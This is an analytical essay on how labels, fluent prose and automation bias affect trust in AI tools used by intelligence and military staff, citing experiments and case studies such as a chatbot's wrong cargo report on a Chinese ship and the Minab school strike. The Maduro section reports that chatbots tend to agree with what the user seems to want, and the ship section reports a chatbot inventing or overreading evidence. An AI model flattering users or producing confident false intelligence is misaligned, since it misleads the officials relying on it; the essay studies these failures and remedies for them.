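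McDermott proposed calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. His best example was the General Problem Solver, a 1950s program that solved puzzles by searching for steps that would bring it closer to a goal. He suggested renaming it the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher", which describes what it did and would have excited few people.

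The same exercise works on the products in this field. A "decision intelligence platform" might become a "record matcher with a map of links". A buyer who reads the plainer name will probably ask the right question, which is how often the product matches the wrong records.

A program can deserve its name, and "understand" is the natural verb for many things today's language models do. McDermott's test allows for this, since a program that performs well enough will impress people even if it is called G0034. The essay gives a good reason to think that names hide what programs do, but it doesn't establish whether they also make people trust the programs more, and McDermott ran no experiment.

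President Trump evidently thinks names matter. At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, he said that all United States documents would call the technology "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it "sound fake and it is not fake" (Walker, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, 2026). Walker points out that researchers already use "superintelligence" for something that surpasses human abilities. According to News Radio 920's *President Trump Demands 'Super Intelligence' Term For AI* (2026), an executive order now requires federal agencies to use the new term but does not bind private companies. Changing the name does not make the chatbots on GenAI.mil any more accurate.

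### Experiments on the label

Markus Langer and colleagues tested the effect of names in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2022). They described decision-making systems to members of the public and varied only the term for the system, such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" or "computer program". In two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants, the term affected how much people trusted the system and how they saw its properties, such as its complexity.

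This is good evidence that wording matters, since nothing else differed between the groups. But the participants had only read about the systems they rated, and they had no answers to check and nothing to lose by trusting the wrong one. A translation program's name presumably matters less to an analyst who has used the program every day for a year and so has much better evidence to judge it by.

The word "AI" can also raise expectations when no AI is involved. In 2024, Agnes Kloft and colleagues told 66 people that an AI system would help them with a task of telling letters apart, but the system was fake. Participants expected to do better with it, even when the researchers had told them it would make them do worse. The sample is small, but the result is close to what McDermott feared.

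Other experiments found the opposite effect. Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu reported in 2024 that people were less willing to buy a product, such as a television, if its description mentioned artificial intelligence. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma* (2025) and found that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than people who said nothing about it. Analysts who mark which parts of an intelligence product came from AI, as Debora Pfaff proposes, might therefore lose readers to colleagues who use AI without disclosing it.

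In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the arguments, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The arguments shifted opinion by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

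These results may conflict because people compare the AI with different things. AI may sound advanced compared with a "computer program" but like a shortcut compared with a conscientious human author. If so, the label "AI-powered" would help a seller whose rival offers ordinary software and hurt an analyst whose reader expected the analyst's own work. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but they show that the word "intelligence" does not always earn trust.

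### Fluent wording and stated confidence

The evidence on prose is more consistent. People tend to believe statements that are easy to take in. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed in 1999 that people were more likely to judge a statement such as "Osorno is in Chile" true if it was printed in an easy-to-read colour.

Clear prose used to be a reasonable, if imperfect, sign of knowledge. Someone who could write three clear pages about a foreign army's supply lines had usually spent months studying them. A chatbot writes equally clear pages whether or not its training text contained anything reliable on the subject, so clear prose is now a far weaker sign of knowledge, and readers may need years to adjust.

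In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to read language models' answers to quiz questions, with explanations, and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made participants even more confident in the answers, although the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

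Explanations have a similar drawback. In an experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues reported in 2025, explanations made participants rely more on a model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. Participants relied less on the incorrect answers when the model also gave sources. This is a reason to prefer the tradecraft standard on describing sources to a general request that a chatbot explain itself.

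Expressing doubt in an AI tool's answers can also help people judge them. In an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more of the questions right. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but") had a weaker effect. Steyvers and colleagues also found that people estimated the accuracy of a model's answers better when its explanations expressed as much doubt as its internal probabilities warranted.

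These remedies work only if the chatbot expresses doubt about the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Saying "I'm not sure" before every answer doesn't help readers tell good answers from bad ones. A product that hedges may also lose customers to one that doesn't.

Unjustified confidence can damage a source's reputation, but only if someone discovers that the source was wrong. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) asked people to judge witnesses in a trial. Participants found a confident witness more believable at first, but after learning of an error, they believed that witness less than one who had been unsure about the same point.

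### Grok and the capture of Maduro

The best-known case of a senior official being impressed by a chatbot comes from Eric Cortellessa's Time profile of Trump, *What Trump Has Built* (1 October 2026). The passage, which *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes at length, describes the December 2025 Grok session that the House Democrats Raskin and Garcia wrote to Trump about. Elon Musk had come to the Oval Office for a "clandestine" meeting, and Trump also asked Grok about his own presidency and legacy. When asked about Venezuelans' reaction, Grok reportedly answered that President Nicolás Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall.

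American forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026, and celebrations followed. Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious", according to Time.

All of this rests on unnamed sources. Time attributes Grok's answer to one official who was present, and Trump's reaction to "officials". Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro’s kidnapping based on Grok’s advice?* (2026) credits Time, as other outlets do, so these stories don't corroborate Time's account. The Bot Mutiny blog post *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) notes that Time printed no response from the White House, Musk or xAI about the exchange.

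A White House official responded to Raskin and Garcia's letter by telling Politico that the White House "preserves all required records in accordance with the law" (quoted in Kimmins, 2026, *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*). The statement neither confirms nor denies the conversation.

It is also unclear whether Grok's answer made any difference. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), an AFP report, says no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. The Democrats' letter to Trump (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026) first asks whether he sought Grok's advice, but on the next page says he consulted Grok and not Congress. Trump may have already decided and been looking for encouragement, and chatbots tend to agree with what the user seems to want.

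Grok's prediction was also only partly right. *People in Venezuela didn't celebrate Maduro's capture out of fear* (Garcia Cano, Janetsky and Arraez, 2026) reported celebrations in the United States and some Latin American countries, but an "anxious quiet" in Caracas. Some of Maduro's supporters burned American flags. A construction worker who had longed for Maduro to go said people didn't dare celebrate because they feared repression. Grok's answer wasn't false, because "many Venezuelans" can include those in Miami, but a president sending troops to Caracas would find a forecast of the reaction there more useful.

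*How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes* (2026) describes a flood of AI-generated images, old footage and misleading videos of the capture and of Venezuelans celebrating. Trump and Musk were among the public figures who shared such material. Someone who judged Grok's forecast by social media that weekend might have been comparing it with fake or misleading posts.

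### How little one success proves

Even if Grok's forecast was right, it was an easy one to make. AP reported credible evidence that Maduro had lost the 2024 election by more than two to one, so anyone who followed the news could have guessed that many people would be glad to see him go.

Suppose a sound adviser, which weighs the evidence, is right 90 percent of the time on questions like this one, and a system that repeats common opinion is right 80 percent of the time. If Trump had thought Grok equally likely to be either, a correct answer should have raised the chance that it was the sound adviser from 50 percent to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.80), or about 53 percent.

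More questions help, but slowly, and misses count for much more than hits.

| Record so far | Chance that the system is the sound kind |
|---|---|
| No questions yet | 50% |
| 1 right | 53% |
| 10 right out of 10 | 76% |
| 9 right out of 10 | 59% |
| 8 right out of 10 | 39% |

Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the adviser is sound by 9/8, and each wrong answer halves them, so one wrong answer cancels about six correct ones. A sound adviser would typically need to answer around 80 questions to bring the probability that it is sound to 95 percent. A user who remembers the correct answers and forgets the wrong ones will reach that level of confidence far too soon.

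It takes fewer questions to tell a sound adviser from one who repeats common opinion if the questions are harder. If common opinion is right only half the time and a sound adviser is right 80 percent of the time, about 15 questions will typically be enough. Trump could have asked whether the Venezuelan army would fight or who would be governing the country a week later (it was Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez). Perhaps he did, since the meeting lasted for hours and Time describes only a little of it.

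People judge human advisers in the same way. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people rated a doctor's decision to operate as better if the patient survived, even though the doctor had known the same facts in both cases. An experienced intelligence officer would expect a president to remember the forecast that came true. But a user can collect successes faster with a chatbot, because it will answer a hundred easy questions in an afternoon.

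### The experiment on officials

Nearly all of these experiments used members of the public, and none tested intelligence officials at work. Officials may be harder to impress because they are trained to ask about sources, or easier because they are short of time and used to receiving confident prose from people who have earned their trust.

An agency could test whether the word "intelligence" and fluent answers raise trust by using questions whose outcomes it now knows. It would collect machine-written answers to them, about half of them wrong, and give each official 20 to read. A computer would randomly assign each official a label for the source: "AI", "super intelligence", "decision intelligence" or "text-generating software". It would also vary whether an answer was polished or in rough notes, and whether it stated any doubt. The officials would then decide, as they do at work, whether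 to put each answer in a draft, look for another source or throw it away.

The most important result is how often officials accept wrong answers. A label that made them accept more of everything would be dangerous, but making them more skeptical of every answer would waste good material. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 45 percent in the acceptance of wrong answers, the agency would need about 1,500 wrong answers under each label. If each official saw ten, that would require 150 officials per label, and somewhat more in practice because each person's choices tend to be similar. The Pentagon could find that many, since GenAI.mil has far more users.

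If users trusted polished answers more even when they were no more accurate, the Pentagon would have to stop treating heavy use as a sign that a tool is worth funding. If only the word "intelligence" raised trust, the problem would be easier to fix, because an agency could rename the product.

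## What experiments show about users following wrong machine advice

A user who trusts a fluent answer too much may still catch a mistake in it before acting. The adopt-first view depends on users doing so often. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether they do, mostly with aircraft and medical images rather than intelligence reports.

### Two kinds of error

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission and omission. A person makes an *error of commission* by following wrong advice, for example by reporting a missile launcher because a classifier mislabelled a milk lorry. A person makes an *error of omission* by overlooking something that the tool failed to flag, such as an intercept that it ranked too low.

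Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran a 1999 experiment with students in a simple flight simulator. Some students had a computer that monitored the gauges for them and was usually right. When it failed to report an event, they responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who monitored the gauges without a computer. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, most of the students who had it followed the recommendation.

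To measure errors of commission, researchers usually ask for an answer, show the machine's advice, and then ask again. If a right answer turns wrong after wrong advice, the advice is the likely cause. When the answer is a number, they can calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 30 percent, sees a tool's estimate of 70 percent and moves to 50 percent, the analyst has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the analyst ignored the tool and 1 if the analyst adopted its figure. The same approach works for chatbots. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) treats a hallucinated reply as the wrong advice and measures whether users follow it.

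Errors of omission are harder to measure because researchers also need a group working without the tool to show what people would have found by themselves. Most recent studies do not measure these errors.

### The nine-country aircraft study

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using a guide to its features. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real ones. They had 10 seconds in the easier rounds and 7 in the harder ones, where a feature was completely hidden.

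After each first answer, most participants received advice and could change their minds. The advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" that either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing", and it was either right or wrong. These three variations made eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants got no advice.

Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people switched their answers, and scored each person's background in AI by combining familiarity, knowledge and experience. Among people advised by an AI, the estimated chance of switching rose and then fell as that score increased.

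| Type of AI background | Switching at the lowest score | Switching at the peak | Switching at the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

They interpret this to mean that beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

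The switching rates alone don't establish this, because switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, and the experts switched less than the supposedly distrustful beginners. Better evidence comes from participants who did badly in practice. Their share of correct switches rose with AI background, from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. However, few people scored near the top of the scale, so the curve is least certain there.

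The task was also very hard for the public. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would give 2.5. The advice was wrong about half the time, however it was described, so on a two-way question it was no better than guessing. Participants had no way to know that, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser described as well tested. The claim of extensive testing raised the share of answers that participants switched by less than two percentage points.

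### West Point cadets

Later, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. It measures automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against the guide.

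| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. Their odds of doing so were still about 60 percent lower after adjustment for practice scores, attitudes to AI, AI background, age and sex. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although the cadets' 3.9 percent represents only 20 mistakes.

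The cause of the gap is much less clear. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the study suggests training to reduce automation bias "could be effective". But nobody assigned cadets to training at random, and the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets and mostly before ChatGPT. The cadets were also far better at identifying aircraft, so they had less need for advice, and adjusting for that skill with five practice rounds is imprecise.

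The cadets also paid more attention to claims of testing. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it wasn't, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. The "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets gave extra weight to an empty assurance. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, which it would be in practice if the claim of testing were true. Officers who respond to evidence of testing still need somebody to make sure the testing happened.

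Neither study tested machine advice on intelligence reports. The participants judged pictures in seconds and had no long texts, conflicting sources or classified material. They also didn't use the tool for days at a time, when people are likely to become careless about checking it. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, whereas an analyst who opens a chatbot usually sees its answer first. The studies therefore can't measure omissions and may understate errors of commission.

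### Rejecting good advice

*Algorithm aversion* means rejecting a machine's advice even though its record warrants following it. This can do as much harm as following wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting a correct identification from the ship's combat system.

The study's figures for aversion are hard to accept. It reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of the rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, and concludes that aversion is far more common than automation bias. But it counts advice as followed only if the person switched to it, so a cadet who was already right and kept the same answer after receiving correct advice seems to count as rejecting it.

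Most of these "rejections" were probably agreements, so the study provides little evidence about aversion. Only about half the rounds had correct advice, so if people had rejected correct advice in 45 percent of all rounds, they would have rejected roughly 90 percent of it. On a two-way question, that would require them to start with the wrong answer at least 90 percent of the time, yet the cadets got 77 percent right in practice.

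Stronger evidence comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a close replica of a real targeting system. The abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Because the test used military personnel and a realistic tool, this finding seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever the computer suggests.

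Still, a soldier who is slowest to accept a machine's recommendation when many civilians may die could be doing what a good commander would want. To call this hesitation aversion in the strict sense, one would have to show that the system's record justified more trust.

In a 2015 study by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, participants chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the person. Analysts at an agency might likewise abandon a translation program after one embarrassing mistake, even if their linguists make more of them.

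*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people often preferred an algorithm's estimate to another person's. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less, which hurt their accuracy. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that quiz teams ignored correct AI answers more often than they followed wrong ones. Teams failed to replace their own wrong answer with the AI's correct one 3.9 percent of the time, and replaced a right answer with the AI's wrong one 1.7 percent of the time.

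How much people trust a machine seems to depend on how good they are at the task, what they have seen the tool do, and what happens if they are wrong. These results don't show that people generally trust machines too much or too little, so an agency can't assume that its analysts will behave like either the students in the flight simulator or the Israeli soldiers.

### Experiments with professionals

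Pathologists may be a better guide to how analysts behave than members of the public, because they make difficult estimates from ambiguous evidence for a living. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with a working AI model, which was very accurate on about half the images and often far off on the rest.

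The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall. But in about 7 percent of assisted judgements, an expert who had been on the right side of a clinical threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

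An agency deciding whether to use such a tool should care most about the overall gain. The 7 percent matters too, because the experts hadn't made these errors when they worked alone, and it may be possible to remove them without losing the benefit.

In *The Devil You Don't Know* (2023), Hood, a researcher at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, gave people tasks that resembled analysts' work, such as counting four-door cars in an image, with advice from a simulated AI. Experienced professionals were more accurate when the display showed the results of six models and how well each fitted the data. They were also more accurate when they could choose between this detailed display and a simple one, whichever they chose. They said they relied more on the detailed advice, but their answers on the tasks showed that they didn't, which is a reason not to measure reliance with a questionnaire.

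In a separate experiment with members of the public, Hood found that people who considered themselves non-experts accepted more of the AI's recommendations when the format changed between practice and the real task. The task was choosing which films to produce, which is very different from intelligence analysis. If the effect holds for analysts, a seller's redesign of the screen could change how much they rely on a product even if the product is no better.

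Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, studied intelligence analysis itself. They randomly gave some of 30 participants an AI tool and compared their work with that of the others. This kind of comparison can show whether a tool helps, but not how often people accept its mistakes, and 30 people are too few to detect anything but a large effect. One of the researchers works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company.

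No public experiment appears to have measured how often working intelligence analysts follow wrong advice from the kind of AI tool they now use. Agencies may have classified results. If so, they could publish the error rates without revealing the sources or the questions.

### Remedies

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer is one of the best-supported ways to keep them from following wrong advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other ways of making users think first, such as a delay before the advice appeared. In their experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did. Participants disliked the most effective designs most, so an agency that lets users choose the interface they like best may end up with a less safe one.

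This remedy suits estimates, such as the chance of an attack, but not summaries. To form a view of a 40-page report before seeing the summary, an analyst would have to read the report, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

Making summaries easier to check is more promising. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Linking each sentence of a summary to its source passage would make checking easier, but it would do little to reveal omissions, because the links lead only to passages the summary used.

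In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and Kim's later experiment with chatbot answers had the same result. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises wider research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a map with the suspected launcher circled helps a user check the claim, while a persuasive written argument that it is a launcher may only make the user more likely to believe it.

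In the Israeli experiments, explanations reduced aversion to the advice and encouraged people to evaluate it more carefully. Aversion may have fallen partly because explanations make people more willing to accept advice in general. Anything that does this will appear to correct aversion if the tool is good and to cause automation bias if it is bad, so nobody can judge an explanation without knowing the tool's error rate.

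Telling users an AI tool's error rate helps. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people read transcripts from a game show and tried to identify the lies. When they used a poor AI adviser without being told its accuracy, they did worse than they would have alone. Their performance recovered when researchers told them how accurate the adviser was. A good adviser helped with or without the disclosure. This supports the verify-first view, because an agency must measure an error rate before it can disclose it.

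Expressions of doubt helped people judge chatbot answers, but a model's stated confidence can be unreliable. In the quiz experiment, when people and the AI disagreed, choosing between their answers based on the model's stated confidence was about as accurate as chance.

There is less evidence for training people with known errors. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated life-support system with an automated adviser. Those who saw the adviser fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, although some still followed a wrong diagnosis. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests its staff for over-reliance on AI. An agency could run these drills by adding a few false summaries to a week's work and telling the analysts afterwards which ones they had missed.

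Analysts may also need practice working without the tool. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' unaided detection of tumours had fallen by about 6 percent three months after AI support was introduced. If analysts lose skill in the same way, a review process that works at first could weaken within six months.

### How many errors reviewers let through

The number of errors that get past reviewers depends on the volume of reports as well as the reviewers' skill. At a hypothetical agency, an AI tool writes 500 reports a day, and 4 percent contain a serious error. Reviewers catch 70 percent of the 20 bad reports, so 6 get through. The agency then doubles production to 1,000 reports a day without hiring more reviewers. At the same error rate, 40 reports are bad. The reviewers have half as much time for each report and catch only 50 percent of the bad ones, so 20 get through, more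 than three times as many as before.

The agency could instead keep the slower pace and check only half the reports. If it picks them at random, its reviewers will see 20 of the 40 bad ones and catch 14. The other 26 will get through, which is worse than skimming everything. Checking half beats skimming only if that half contains at least 29 of the 40 bad reports. This is realistic if errors cluster in, say, one language or one kind of source, but the agency first has to measure where they occur.

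More checks per report would also reduce the number of errors that get through. If three reviewers each caught half the errors independently, only 5 of the 40 would remain, and the NSA's promise to "double-, triple-check" its output would be a strong safeguard. But keeping that promise would take three times the staff hours, and in practice reviewers tend to miss the same plausible mistakes.

As a tool improves, its errors become rarer, and reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. A lower catch rate is still no reason to prefer a worse tool. If the error rate on 500 reports fell from 4 percent to 1 percent, only 5 bad reports would get through even if reviewers caught none.

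Some officials already doubt that human review is feasible. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Rojas wants the tools to do the work and then report back, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026). Ajay Phogat, an adviser at the US border agency, spoke in favour of keeping humans in the loop at the same event.

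Rojas would let AI agents run alone only with minimal privileges, continuous network monitoring and a good risk-management framework. These measures sensibly limit the damage an agent can do to computers, but they won't reveal a wrong date in a report. Rojas was speaking about the resources of the Agriculture Department, which isn't an intelligence service. But any agency that adopts AI because it has too few people to read everything may also have too few to check what the AI writes.

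### The study that would settle it for analysts

An agency could answer the question by randomly dividing its own working analysts into four groups and giving them old cases whose outcomes it knows. The first group would work without AI, and the second would use the tool as sold. The third would record a judgement before seeing the tool's answer, and the fourth would use a version that links each claim to its source. All four groups would have the same material and deadlines, and nothing they wrote would go to a real reader.

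The researchers would plant errors, including false statements and missing reports, in the tool's output at a realistic rate. If 4 percent of summaries contained errors, each analyst would need to review 500 summaries to encounter 20 errors. At 25 summaries a day, this would take four working weeks, long enough for the work to become routine. Halfway through, the researchers could double the daily load for some analysts to see whether they catch a smaller share of errors.

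An experiment would need to show each group about 900 machine errors to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 20 to 15 percent in the share that analysts accept. That would take 45 analysts per group if each saw 20 errors, or perhaps 90, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. Four groups of 90 would total 360 people, a small fraction of the more than 7,000 NSA analysts who had already tried generative AI.

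The researchers should count how often analysts accept wrong statements, overlook missing reports and reject correct advice, then score the final assessments against what happened. If the analysts using the tool as sold caught nearly all the planted errors at full workload, the agency could reasonably expect to correct the tool's mistakes in everyday use. If they missed many but still wrote more accurate assessments than the group without AI, the tool would be worth using with whichever safeguard worked best. If their assessments were less accurate, the agency should stop relying on the tool for that task, even if its analysts like it.

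## What known failures show about human checking in practice

A working agency does not know in advance which answers are wrong, as researchers do when they plant errors in an experiment. The public usually learns of a failure from a leak or an inquiry. Enough is known about three recent cases to trace how an error got past the people who might have stopped it, although one of them may not be an AI failure.

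### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, a Hawaii-based headquarters for American special forces, was studying intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest and asked a chatbot about it. According to CNN's reporting, summarised in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong, and the analyst then had AI write up the result in the military's usual report format.

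That report told the rest of the military that the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report "immediately set off alarm bells", Lillis and Cohen wrote in the CNN story, and forces prepared to intercept the vessel. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, learned that AI had helped to produce it, and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

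All of this rests on four unnamed people, who didn't all confirm every detail. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the passages that show who said what. All four described the plan to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with a third source, said that aircraft were already in the air. The most quoted remarks, that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war", came from one person.

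The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific didn't respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, didn't immediately answer a request from the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

If the account is right, the analyst's own check failed first. The analyst either didn't compare the chatbot's conclusion with the underlying intelligence or compared them and missed the error. It isn't clear whether a supervisor had to approve the report before it went out. The people who received it started planning an operation, apparently because it looked like the other intelligence reports they relied on.

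The last check worked, but the published accounts don't explain what prompted it. The military can expect the same protection next time if a rule requires a second look at the evidence before any boarding, but not if the check happened only because one suspicious officer asked where the claim came from.

People also check alarming claims more carefully than reassuring ones. Senior officers will question a report that sends armed troops towards a Chinese ship. If the chatbot had made the opposite mistake and described real centrifuge parts as farm machinery, no aircraft would have taken off, and probably nobody would have looked again.

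CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, so it's unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It may have invented an item, which anyone could have discovered in minutes by opening the manifest. Or it may have read a real item correctly but concluded too much from it, since nuclear programmes use pumps, valves and strong alloys that ordinary factories also buy. Only a specialist would reliably catch the second mistake, and a link to the source document wouldn't help much.

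It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, though the difference may be small. A former senior official quoted in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) called the internal tools "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The CIA's Osiris, for example, runs on commercial models (Fortune, 2024). But neither Osiris nor the GenAI.mil portal is an obvious candidate for the chatbot, because both are for unclassified material. The analyst was presumably using a tool on a classified network or breaking the rules.

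American intelligence has made nearly the same mistake without a chatbot. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. In 2026, though, one analyst could go from a question to a finished report with software doing the interpretation and the writing, so fewer colleagues had a reason to read the evidence.

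### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. According to Klare, American officials told the *New York Times* that an investigation had found the United States responsible.

The reported death tolls differ, partly because the lowest counts only children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports more than 150 deaths, and Klare reports more than 170, mostly students. CNN (2026) reported nearly 200 children and adults killed.

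The accounts agree that the building had once belonged to a military compound and that American target data still listed it as military. They differ on how the outdated listing remained in the data and who could have stopped the strike.

According to one account, a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised by The Decoder, the failure was due to unconnected databases. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool wasn't linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. The *New York Times* reported that the imagery was seven years old.

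The target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's auditors had criticised the system in 2020. In this version of events, someone checked properly, but the institution had no way to get the result to the people who needed it.

CNN's account, based on three sources, is more critical of the commanders. It says senior officers bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date, and approved strikes, including the one on the school.

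Both accounts can be true, since the commanders may have seen a warning that the entry was old without ever seeing the 2019 note. But the two accounts call for different remedies. Linking two databases would have delivered the note, but a commander who overrides a warning about an old entry could override the note too. A rule that nobody may strike a site with an expired entry until an analyst has looked at a recent picture would address both problems, if commanders can't waive it.

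The military also has an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed targets before the campaign, but nobody has publicly established whether it vetted this one. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping the step on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's first director, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

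The role of AI is the least settled part. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside the Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that doesn't show that the school was among them. Klare describes a preliminary assessment in which Central Command found that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he also says AI's part in the strike is unclear. Officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was an unlikely cause and spoke of "human error in wartime".

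Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, go further and say that people were to blame. By their account, the compound would have been on a list that Central Command built up over decades and military lawyers examined. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, and the compound was a known, fixed target.

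Much of that describes how the process normally works, which is weaker evidence than a record of what the reviewers did that week. The accounts may also use "AI-generated list" for different things. If people had put the compound in the database years earlier and Maven then ranked the day's targets from that database, the software generated a list that contained a human error. A log of each step would quickly show where the error came from. The public evidence does not prove that Minab was an AI failure, but it is too early to say that AI had no part in it.

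Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, according to Reuters. Software might well have found the school if it had searched for such clues, but it would have repeated the error faster if it had assumed the target database was correct. No published test shows which the military's systems would have done.

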